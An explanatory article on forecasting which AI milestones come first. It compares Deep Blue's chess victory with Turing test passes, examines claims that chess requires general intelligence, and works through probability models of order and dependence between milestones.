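# Forecasting the Order of AI Milestones: Chess, the Turing Test and How Dependence Is Judged

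## What counts as mastering chess and as passing the Turing test

Forecasting the order of AI milestones means estimating which of several achievements will come first and how much one depends on another. A milestone is a stated achievement that a judge can rule to have happened or not by a given date. The judge follows written rules called resolution criteria. Two of the oldest milestones in the field are beating the world chess champion and passing the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in a text conversation.

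The chess milestone came first, in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in New York. Reports of a program passing a controlled, open-ended Turing test came only in the 2020s. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) presented their experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the first pass of the standard version, in which a judge questions a machine and a person side by side. Deep Blue was built only to play chess, whereas GPT-4.5 is a large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text and handles many kinds of task.

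The 28-year gap between these events depends on which of several chess results and conversation tests one picks.

### Several events under one name

Someone forecasting when a computer would beat the world chess champion could have considered the question settled in 1994, when a program called Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament, where players have much less time than in ordinary play. Histories usually leave out this game and start with February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of a six-game match against Kasparov in Philadelphia. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, count it as the first loss by a world champion to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov still won the match, with three wins and two draws in the remaining games.

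Reporters learned to state the time limit when they reported a machine's win over a chess champion. When Deep Blue won the second game of the 1997 rematch, *Deep Blue Turns Tables on Kasparov, Evens Match* (Los Angeles Times, 1997) called it the second machine win over a champion at the standard rate of 40 moves in two hours.

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 for a prize fund of $1.1 million, of which $700,000 went to the winner. Deep Blue now had 512 special chess chips and examined roughly 200 million positions a second, which IBM described as twice its speed the year before. Yergin's *A Blast from the past* (2005), a forum post, preserves the match rules. Each player had two hours for the first 40 moves, one hour for the next 20 and half an hour for the rest. An IBM operator made the machine's moves on the board and could offer a draw, accept one or resign without consulting the program.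 IBM could also replace the hardware or software during a game, provided it was not Kasparov's turn to move. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, appointed the arbiter and ran an appeals board.

IBM was therefore both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor who paid the neutral officials. Schaeffer and Plaat thought this was a fair concern, though they did not question the officials' integrity. Kasparov also complained that he had not received full printouts of the machine's calculations. Organisers set stricter terms for his 2003 match against another program, Deep Junior. The rules in ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* gave him the latest version of the program six months ahead and required the operator to give the arbiter the machine's log file immediately after each game.

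Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The Computer History Museum, in *Garry Kasparov, C.J. Tan, and Monroe Newborn* (1997), describes the result as the first defeat of a reigning champion by a computer in a match under standard tournament time controls. Every qualifier in that description is needed, and the computer still came close to missing the milestone that month. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found to be a draw. If he had played on and drawn, and the other five results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Those results might have changed, since Kasparov said that this loss spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. He lost the last game in 19 moves after a blunder in the opening.

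Schaeffer and Plaat declined to call Deep Blue the best player in the world because they thought Kasparov had played better chess but wasted his chances, and because the machine had not yet faced the other leading grandmasters.

Another test is to compare Elo ratings, which are calculated from players' past results. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. By this measure, machines passed humans in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The program Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902, and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, 2851. A lead of 51 points implies an expected score of about 57%. Deep Blue had scored 58% in 1997, but over only six games, where a single half-point shifts the figure by eight percentage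 points. A rating draws on many more games and opponents. However, the machine and human ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison depends on how closely their scales match.

"Chess mastery" can mean a tournament game won in 1996, a match won in 1997 or the higher rating in 2006. This ten-year spread usually matters only if the milestone being compared with chess mastery falls within it, or if someone uses the date to check a forecast that didn't specify which event counted.

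### Turing's imitation game

A precursor of the Turing test involved chess. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined a weak player facing an unseen opponent, either another weak player or an operator following a chess program worked out on paper. Turing thought the player could find it quite hard to tell which.

Two years later, Turing used conversation instead of chess. His 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a party game for a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, reads their written answers, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator get this wrong. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing supposed that her best strategy was to tell the truth, although the man can also claim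 to be the woman.

Turing then gave the man's role to a machine. He wanted to know if interrogators would make mistakes at the same rate as they had with two human players, and he offered this question as a substitute for "Can machines think?"

Read literally, the test has two stages. Interrogators first try to tell a man from a woman, and their success rate sets the pass mark for the machine in the second stage. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments to include both. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 man–woman games (43%), which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so a machine would have to reduce their accuracy to about chance. Most experimenters skip the first stage and just ask the judge to pick out the human.

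Turing also did not say how long the game should last or whether the interrogator should know that a machine is playing. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described a different version of the test, in which a jury questions a single contestant, either a machine or a person, and the machine has to convince a good share of the jury that it is human.

### What later versions change

Organisers and experimenters filled these gaps in different ways. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019. In 2014, the organisers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Among recent experiments, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used the format with one contestant at a time.

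| Version | Whom the judge questions | Length | Judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Machine and human | No limit given | "Average" interrogator | Judges err as often as in the man–woman game |
| Turing, 1952 | One contestant | No limit given | Jury of non-experts | A good share of the jury convinced |
| Loebner Prize, silver medal | Machine and human | 5 to 25 minutes | Lay people at first, with specialists from 2004 | Half the judges fooled |
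| Goostman event, 2014 | Machine and human | 5 minutes | A jury | More than 30% fooled |
| Jones and colleagues | One contestant | 5 minutes | Online volunteers and students | Comparison with 50% |
| Jones and Bergen | Machine and human | 5 minutes, later also 15 | Online volunteers and students | Chosen as the human not significantly less than 50% of the time |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Machine and human | No limit | University members without expertise in computing or philosophy | As in Turing, 1950 |

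The meaning of a score depends on how many contestants the judge questions at once. A judge who meets one contestant at a time can call everybody human, so 50% is not a natural dividing line. In a study by Jones and colleagues, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its conversations, but they called real people human more often. When the judge has to choose which of two contestants is the human, the machine's and the person's scores add up to 100%, and 50% means that the judge cannot tell them apart. This format is also harder for the machine, because it has to seem at least as human as a person the judge is questioning at the same time.

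A short time limit makes the judge's task harder. The five-minute limit and the 30% mark used at the Goostman event both come from a forecast Turing made about the year 2000, not from his rules. In the side-by-side format, the two contestants share the five minutes, so the judge has only about half of it for the machine. A chatbot can use up more of that time by giving long answers. When Temtsin and colleagues removed the limit, the median game with a machine lasted 12 minutes, and only four of all 74 games ended within five. However, they did not find that judges were more accurate in longer games, so their data do not show that the time limit alone explains why other experimenters reported passes and they did not.

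Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines. A test with lay judges meets that condition but is also easier to pass. Critics of the first Loebner contest complained that its judges had been easy to fool, and later organisers brought in computer scientists, philosophers and journalists.

The number of games can also determine whether a machine passes. Suppose the machine passes if judges choose it as the human at a rate "not significantly below 50%". A machine chosen in three games out of ten would pass, because pure guessing would produce a score that low or lower about 17% of the time. At thirty out of a hundred, the same rate, it would clearly fail. A criterion of this type means little unless the number of games is large and the experimenters fix it in advance.

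The rules may also specify what persona the machine can adopt. Goostman's supposed age and imperfect English gave the jury a reason to forgive odd answers. In the study by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 passed when instructed to play a particular character, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that performance fell sharply without those instructions. Resolution criteria therefore also need to specify whether a pass is credited to the model alone or to the model with its instructions.

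### Dates, order and dependence

Four terms cover most of what forecasters claim about such milestones.

A *date forecast* gives either the probability that AI systems reach a milestone by a given date or the year by which the forecaster thinks they are 50% likely to reach it. An example is "an even chance that a computer beats the world champion by 1998".

An *order forecast* gives the probability that one milestone comes before another, as in "a 90% chance that a computer beats the world champion before any program passes the Turing test".

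A *strict precondition* is a milestone without which another cannot happen. For example, a machine cannot win a match against the champion without winning at least one game, since draws alone leave the score level.

A *shared driver* is a common cause that moves the dates of several milestones together, even though none of them requires another. For example, faster and cheaper processors helped Deep Blue search more positions and later helped developers train large language models, but developers could build a language model without first building a champion chess program.

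The order of events is not enough to distinguish these relations. Chess would come before conversation if mastering chess were a strict precondition for passing the Turing test, but also if a shared driver had advanced both and chess were easier.

The order of the milestones also depends on the rules for judging them. Suppose two people bet in 1970 on whether a computer would beat the world chess champion before a program passed the Turing test. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby created PARRY, which imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Psychiatrists who compared transcripts of its conversations with those of real patients could tell which was which only about half the time. If the bet required only that expert judges do no better than guessing, the Turing test came first, 25 years before Deep Blue's match. If it required free conversation on any subject, with a person and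 a machine answering side by side, PARRY did not qualify, and chess came first when Deep Blue won in 1997.

Stricter rules for the Turing test would not have changed that second verdict, because an order question is settled once the first milestone occurs. Someone who thinks that no program has yet properly passed the test can still agree that chess came first.

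## Why one AI capability has been treated as a precondition for another

Order alone does not show that one milestone depended on another, so a claim of dependence needs other evidence or reasoning. People who linked chess to conversation, or to intelligence in general, have relied on four grounds.

*Containment* means that one task includes the other. A program cannot pass an arithmetic exam if it cannot add.

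*Shared mechanism* means that both tasks require the same faculty, such as reasoning, so a machine that can do one already has much of what it needs for the other.

*Analogy with people* means that two abilities go together in humans and so should go together in machines.

*Staged engineering* means that developers need one capability as a tool for building the other.

Containment, where one task includes another, is the only ground that can establish a strict precondition from the task descriptions alone. The other grounds depend on how machines actually come to do a task, and no machine played chess well enough to check the best-known claims about it when they appeared.

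### Containment

Turing's 1950 paper includes sample questions an interrogator might ask. The contestant declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It then takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Finally, it says it plays chess, and the interrogator describes a position in which the contestant has a king and a rook against the interrogator's lone king. After 15 seconds, the contestant gives checkmate with a rook move.

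Chess is therefore part of the test, at least when a judge brings it up. But this problem is among the easiest in chess. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played the same ending, king and rook against king. According to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the machine forced checkmate in a few moves however its human opponent played. Explicit rules exist for this ending, so the machine did not need to be good at chess in general.

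The contestant in the dialogue could have said that it did not play chess. Many people don't, so the judge would have learned little from the answer. But a contestant who could not write verse, add, play any game or discuss any book would soon look suspicious. To get through a long, open conversation, a contestant needs a range of ordinary abilities, even if it does not need any particular one.

The Turing test does not require champion-level chess. Almost nobody could beat Kasparov, so a judge cannot expect a human contestant to, and a machine that played that well might be recognized as a machine. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man risks being too fast and accurate, which may be why the contestant in Turing's sample dialogue pauses and gets the sum wrong. Turing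 assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a person naturally would, so a program as strong as Deep Blue would have to hide most of its strength.

A chess match does not involve conversation either. The players have to choose legal moves within a time limit, but they never have to explain them.

### The claim that chess needs general intelligence

Many people believed that a machine could not play chess well without being intelligent in other ways. Containment is too weak to support this belief, which is older than computers. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces it back to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine of 1770 with a human player hidden inside. He writes that people widely took skill at chess as a strong sign of general intelligence. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* partly attributes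 the long history of chess computers to this belief.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, called chess the intellectual game par excellence. They said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger quotes the same sentence from a 1973 paper in which Simon defended chess as a subject for AI research.

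The argument linking chess to other intellectual work starts from the claim that skilled chess requires thinking. People use the same kind of thinking in other intellectual work, so a machine that plays skilled chess must have captured something that work needs too. The claim that skilled chess requires thinking is the doubtful one, because all the evidence for it came from human players.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that could do so would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. If invited to play, it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that a program with this ability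 would not stay confined to chess. He presented this as personal opinion that might change.

Both claims amount to saying that if a machine masters chess, it has general intelligence or something close to it. People could draw opposite lessons from this. Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, had reason to see chess as a shortcut to understanding intelligence. Hofstadter thought nobody would build a champion program without building a generally intelligent one, so a program that could talk about poetry would arrive no later than one that could beat the champion.

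### Chess as search

Shannon had already described a way to play chess that needed no general intelligence. His program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, and stops after a fixed number of moves. It then scores each final position. In Shannon's sample formula, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of moves available. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. In one example, the worst outcomes after three possible moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move that guarantees +1.

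Chess is difficult for a machine because there are so many possible positions. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line of play every millionth of a second would need more than 10^90 years to work through them all before choosing its first move. If it looked only three moves ahead for each side, it would still have about a billion positions to score, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at the same speed.

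Shannon expected a program of this kind to be slow and weak. He proposed that it should instead follow forceful moves, such as checks and captures, further than quiet ones. Human masters are far more selective than any program he described. In an experiment he cited, a master examined only 44 positions before choosing a move. But Shannon thought computers should rely more on calculation than people do, because they were fast and accurate but poor at recognising familiar situations.

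He also wrote that the ideal machine would have a "chess organ", a part designed only for chess calculations, but that the cost seemed prohibitive. IBM later gave Deep Blue chips of this kind, and at 200 million positions a second it could examine a billion in five seconds. Tech Monitor gave an estimate of two moves a second for Kasparov. Since the two played about equally well despite a hundred-million-fold difference in speed, they were very unlikely to be choosing their moves in the same way.

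Faster chips mattered, but so did better methods. One method, alpha–beta search, lets a program stop examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already considered. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon, two of the researchers who had expected chess to lead to the core of human thought, among the people who independently invented this method of playing by calculation.

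### What Deep Blue refuted

Hofstadter speculated that a program with general intelligence could learn to beat everyone at chess, and that no other kind of program could. Deep Blue refuted the second idea in 1997 by winning without general intelligence, but its victory did not bear on the first. Evidence about human players could never have supported the second idea, because it shows only how people master chess and doesn't rule out other ways a machine might.

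Hofstadter had begun to change his mind a year earlier. When Deep Blue won the opening game of the 1996 match, he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, much as people can fly without flapping wings. In 2007 he admitted that he would not have predicted that what he called a rather boring kind of program would beat the champion. In an interview that Longreads quotes, he said that we can't learn anything about how people play chess from how Deep Blue plays.

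He therefore gave up the link between chess and intelligence but kept his view of intelligence. Shannon had foreseen this choice in 1950, when he wrote that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Many people chose to narrow it, and the computer scientist McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noted the rush to explain that the winning machine was not actually intelligent.

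Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, wrote about the speculation after Kasparov had won the 1996 match and before he lost the rematch. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalled that it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, and he judged that Deep Blue had already disproved it. The program could only produce extraordinarily good moves. It could not answer questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

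Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter had been right at a deeper level. In his view, Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find and exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses, an ability that is the subject of Hofstadter's book. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program overcame that ability at chess. But if Kasparov's victory in 1996 was evidence that abstract thinking matters in chess, his defeat in 1997 has to count as evidence against it. The claim that a reasoner who can think abstractly will be more creative and adaptable across many tasks survives, but no chess match can settle it.

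### Analogy with people

The claims about chess were persuasive partly because abilities go together in people. Someone who plays chess well can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new game. In *Game Playing*, Epstein contrasts programs that play many board games at least as well as the best humans with human players, who also learn, plan and combine several kinds of knowledge.

In people, chess skill and conversation have common causes that a machine may lack. Every chess master has a human brain and grew up among people who talk. The analogy with human development also gives the wrong order for machines. Children learn to talk years before any of them plays chess well, so a forecaster who expected machines to develop like people would have expected conversation before chess.

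The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a reason to expect such reversals in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. The effort a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

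Chess and conversation fit this pattern, since almost everyone learns to talk and very few people master chess. But some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as comparing two short numbers, and others were long difficult for both, such as finding a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades. Moravec's observation therefore weakens arguments that use human difficulty to predict machine difficulty, but it does not provide a new ranking of tasks.

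### AI-complete problems

Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would mean solving the whole problem of building a machine with human-level intelligence. They adapted the name from "NP-complete", a term in the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a class called NP and every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

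The term "AI-complete" is only loosely analogous to "NP-complete". Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing that other problems can be converted into it, but there is no generally accepted proof that any problem is AI-complete. Researchers who use the label usually mean that they see no way to solve the problem without building general AI. They have often applied it to translation between languages, because a translator sometimes has to know about the world to choose the right word. Even so, developers built useful, though imperfect, translation programs years before anyone reported that a program had passed a controlled Turing test.

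Open-ended conversation is a stronger candidate. Turing thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", so a judge with enough time can pose other problems as questions. A judge with five minutes can try only a few, so passing a short test is much weaker evidence that the machine could handle the rest.

Chess was a poor candidate from the start. Shannon recommended it because its rules and goal are sharply defined, it was neither trivial nor too difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. These features also allow a program to play well without knowledge of any other subject, and no one can pose a problem in law or gardening as a chess position. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, identified another limit when he wrote, in a remark quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs depend on the limited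 number of moves they effectively have to consider at each turn.

*Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to choose tests of AI progress, describes a recurring mistake in which someone proposes a test that seems to have no mechanical solution, someone else finds one, and people then decide that the test never required intelligence. According to the essay, people used chess as a stand-in for reasoning because it was easy to score. Tasks that are easy to score tend to have clear limits, which make shortcuts more likely.

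### Staged engineering

Work on chess might have been a useful step towards general intelligence even if the game did not require it. Shannon hoped that a solution would act "as a wedge" for other problems, such as building machines that could translate languages, carry out logical deductions or route telephone calls. At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing mentioned two starting points: an abstract activity such as chess, or giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as a child is taught. He said he did not know which was right and that researchers should try both.

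Turing's paper also gives a clearer example of one capability as a tool for acquiring another. He imagined teaching a "child machine" partly with rewards and punishments. If the teacher had no other channel, he argued, the amount of information reaching the machine could hardly exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A machine that could already follow orders in some simple language would need far fewer of them. Language would therefore be a practical precondition for teaching the machine much else, although a developer with enough time or a different training method could in principle do without it.

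Chess turned out to be a less useful tool than Shannon had hoped. Ensmenger argues that computer chess research produced many programs, papers and tournaments but little fundamental theory. The search methods that won tournaments drew researchers away from ideas with wider uses. McCarthy made a similar complaint, quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match*. AI researchers had called chess their fruit fly, after the insect geneticists study because it is easy to work with, but he thought they had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies to win races.

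Some chess research did teach researchers about reasoning. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy called the win the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. He credited other chess research with more scientific value, in a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces. The computer scientist Barbara Liskov had shown that chess books teach certain endings by having the reader compare two positions and recognise which is better, rather than by giving a procedure to follow. McCarthy thought that AI systems would need this kind of comparison.

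His example shows that chess could help researchers study intelligence, but not that chess was necessary. Staged engineering makes one milestone a strict precondition for another only if developers have no other way to get the same tool.

### Why the route matters

Whether one AI capability is needed for another is a separate question from whether it is evidence for the other, and the two answers depend on different routes to the second capability.

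The claim that passing the Turing test requires champion chess covers every route to passing the test, so a single route that avoids champion chess refutes it. GPT-4.5's developers took such a route when they trained it on text. Deep Blue was the same kind of counterexample to Hofstadter's claim.

Whether champion chess is *evidence* that a Turing test pass is near depends on how the machine learned to play. Deep Blue was a special-purpose system, so its victory showed that computing was getting cheaper and that its engineers were skilled, but very little about conversation. If a general-purpose system had instead beaten Kasparov after reading chess books and discussing its games with a coach, its victory would have been strong evidence that a Turing test pass was close, because the system would already have understood a good deal of English. Champion chess would still not have been necessary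 for passing the test, because the same system could have learned to converse without studying chess.

This distinction makes the old claims easier to defend than their failure in 1997 suggests. In 1958, and even in 1979, it looked doubtful that a special-purpose system could win the championship. Shannon had predicted that simple search would play badly, and nobody could be sure that chips would become fast enough. Someone who expected calculation to fall short could reasonably argue that a champion program would need something closer to human understanding, but this was a judgement about what engineers could foreseeably build, and it was a mistake to treat it as a fact about chess.

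Precondition claims are also more plausible when the later milestone is broad. Newell argued in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that any intellectual task of sufficient scope requires functions such as representing information, recognising things and acquiring knowledge, though systems can implement them in very different ways. Chess is narrow enough that a program can play it with limited versions of some of these functions. An executive assistant has to deal with unfamiliar people and remember earlier requests, so a system doing that job could leave out fewer of them.

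Forecasters can also rule out special-purpose systems in the resolution criteria. *Toward Better AI Milestones* does this for new theorems, scientific discoveries and engineering designs by excluding results from narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Meeting the milestone is then better evidence of broad progress. But the rule makes it true by definition that the milestone requires a general-purpose system, so meeting it would not show whether the task itself needs one. If Hofstadter's question had excluded programs that only play chess, Deep Blue would not have counted against him, but his answer would have been much less interesting.

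A claim that one capability is a precondition for another is most useful when its author says in advance which routes it covers and why the alternatives are likely to fail. Such a claim may be reasonable for a few decades and then become false when hardware gets cheaper or someone invents a new method. A forecaster does better to express it as a probability tied to a date than as a permanent fact about the two tasks.

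## How order and dependence are expressed in probabilities

For example, a forecaster might give a computer a 60% chance of beating the world chess champion by a certain date, and a program a 20% chance of passing the Turing test by the same date. These two date forecasts alone do not show whether the forecaster thinks the milestones are connected.

### What two date forecasts leave open

If a computer beats the chess champion in 60 of 100 equally likely futures and a program passes the Turing test in 20, P(both) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It is 0.2 if all 20 Turing futures are among the 60 chess futures, and 0 if they are all among the 40 futures without a chess win.

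The general rule for two events A and B goes by the name of the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit rises above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) gives the example of two events with probabilities of 50% and 60%, which must occur together in at least 10 futures out of 100. It describes a technique that Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966, in which experts estimate how each event would change the probability of every other if it occurred.

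The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A: P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). P(Turing given chess) can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2/0.6, or one third, and P(chess given Turing) anything from 0 to 1.

The same two date forecasts give more information about order. In at least 40 of the 60 futures where the chess milestone is reached by the deadline, the Turing test has not been passed by then. Chess therefore comes first in at least 40 futures and at most 60, and the Turing test comes first in at most 20. In the remaining futures, neither milestone has been reached by the deadline.

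### Three accounts of the same forecasts

If the forecaster thinks the milestones are independent, learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other, and P(both) is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The milestones could also share a driver. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast world, the chance of a chess win by the deadline is 0.9 and the chance of a Turing pass is 0.4. In the slow world, the chances are 0.3 and 0. Averaging over the two worlds gives 0.6 and 0.2 again. Within each world the milestones are independent, so P(both) is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the fast world and zero in the slow one, for an average of 0.18.

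Finally, the forecaster might believe that champion chess is a strict precondition for passing the Turing test. Every future in which the test is passed then also includes champion chess, so P(both) is 0.20, the highest value the Fréchet bounds allow.

| | Independence | Shared driver | Strict precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(both) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| P(Turing given chess) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
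| P(chess given Turing) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| P(Turing given no chess) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

Independence is easy to distinguish from the other two accounts, but the shared driver and the strict precondition are hard to tell apart. The shared driver allows two futures in 100 in which a program passes the Turing test and no computer has beaten the chess champion, while the strict precondition allows none. A forecaster who says "about 30%" for P(Turing given chess) could hold either view.

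Observing the outcome would rarely show which account is correct. Suppose an observer initially considers the two accounts equally likely, then sees both milestones reached by the deadline. This outcome had a probability of 0.20 under the strict precondition and 0.18 under the shared driver, so the observer's confidence in the precondition should rise from 50% to 0.20/0.38, or about 53%. A Turing pass without a chess win would refute the precondition, but it has only a 2% chance of happening even if the shared-driver account is correct.

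A different shared driver could produce exactly the same probabilities as the strict precondition. Suppose the chance of a chess win is 1 in the fast world and 0.2 in the slow one, and the Turing figures stay at 0.4 and 0. The date forecasts are still 0.6 and 0.2, and P(both) is now 0.20. No program passes the Turing test here without a chess win, yet the chess win contributes nothing to the pass. Chess is so much easier that a program always wins at it when progress is fast enough for the Turing test. A forecast of 100% for "chess given Turing" therefore does not show that the forecaster believes in a precondition.

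### The probability of an order

A forecaster who wants to know which milestone will come first, however long it takes, needs a model of the waiting times. The simplest model, the exponential distribution, assumes that a milestone that has not yet happened always has the same chance of happening in the next month. If the milestone has a constant rate of a per year, the probability that it has still not happened after t years is e^(−at), and the average wait is 1/a years.

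Let milestone A have rate a and milestone B have rate b, and suppose that they are independent. The probability that A happens in a short interval of length dt at time t is a·e^(−at) dt. For A to be first, B must still be outstanding, which has probability e^(−bt). Multiplying these and adding up over all possible times gives

P(A before B) = ∫₀^∞ a·e^(−at) · e^(−bt) dt = a / (a + b)

If the average wait is 10 years for chess and 30 years for the Turing test, the rates are 1/10 and 1/30, and the probability that chess comes first is 0.75. Sigman (2016) proves the formula in a set of lecture notes and applies it to two computer monitors with average lifetimes of four and two years. The monitor with the four-year average still has a one-in-three chance of breaking first.

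Sigman also proves that the wait for the first event has rate a + b, and that this wait has the same distribution whichever event comes first. For chess and the Turing test, the average wait is 7.5 years. Knowing that the first milestone arrived surprisingly early therefore doesn't help identify which one it was.

The formula extends to longer sequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013) treats three events as runners in a race. For a given order, the first runner has to beat both of the others, and then the second has to beat the third. Because the rates never change, the second contest does not depend on the first, so the two probabilities multiply. With three equal rates, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If a third milestone with an average wait of 60 years joins chess and the Turing test, the most likely order is chess, then the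 Turing test, then the third milestone. That order has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, so a forecaster can be fairly confident about each step and still expect the whole sequence to be wrong.

Constant rates describe chess computers poorly, because the machines improved for decades before Deep Blue's victory. A computer's chance of beating the champion in a given year was surely higher in 1995 than in 1960. But the formula still holds if both rates rise over time and the ratio between them stays the same. With the three-to-one ratio in this example, chess still has a 75% chance of coming first.

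The formula fails when the forecaster is much surer of the dates than an exponential distribution allows. With an average wait of 10 years, the exponential model gives a 37% chance that the milestone takes longer than 10 years and a 5% chance that it takes longer than 30. Suppose the forecaster is certain that chess will take between 5 and 15 years and the Turing test between 25 and 35. The averages are still 10 and 30, but chess is now certain to come first. Two average or median dates are therefore not enough to forecast the order without knowing how uncertain each one is.

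The exponential model also lets the forecaster turn the date forecasts of 60% and 20% into an order forecast. A 60% chance by the deadline corresponds to a rate of 0.92 per deadline period, and a 20% chance to a rate of 0.22. If the milestones are independent, these rates give chess about an 80% chance of coming first.

### A shared pace moves the dates but not the order

The independence assumption looks just as doubtful if the milestones share a cause. Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986), in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system*, similarly objected to the usual assumption that machine parts fail independently, because a harsh environment tends to make all of them fail early.

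Lai (1987), in a *Letter to the Editor*, wrote their model in a form that carries over easily to milestones. Give each part a lifetime under test conditions, Y₁ and Y₂, and divide both by the same random factor η (the Greek letter eta):

T₁ = Y₁/η and T₂ = Y₂/η

For milestones, η is the pace of progress. If η is 2, every milestone arrives in half the time. Since η is always positive, T₁ is smaller than T₂ exactly when Y₁ is smaller than Y₂, so the pace does not affect the order. The probability that the milestone with rate a comes before the one with rate b is ηa / (ηa + ηb), which is still a / (a + b).

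Suppose the pace is equally likely to be double or half what the forecaster assumed. The average waits for chess and the Turing test are 5 and 15 years at the fast pace, and 20 and 60 years at the slow one. Chess has a 75% chance of coming first at either pace, and therefore overall. But the dates are now correlated. The probability of a Turing pass within ten years is 32%, but it rises to 38% if a computer is known to have beaten the champion within those ten years, because the win makes the fast pace more likely.

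The dates are more strongly linked when the pace is more uncertain. *On a Generalization of a Model by Lindley and Singpurwalla* (Bandyopadhyay and Basu, 1990) gives the correlation between the two dates when the pace follows a gamma distribution, a standard model for an uncertain positive quantity. The correlation is 1/k for k greater than 2, where k is a parameter that gets smaller as the pace gets more uncertain. At k = 4, which means a typical error of about 50% in the pace, the correlation is 0.25. Chess has a 75% chance of coming first at every value of k, so two forecasters can agree completely about the order and disagree about whether the milestones are linked at all.

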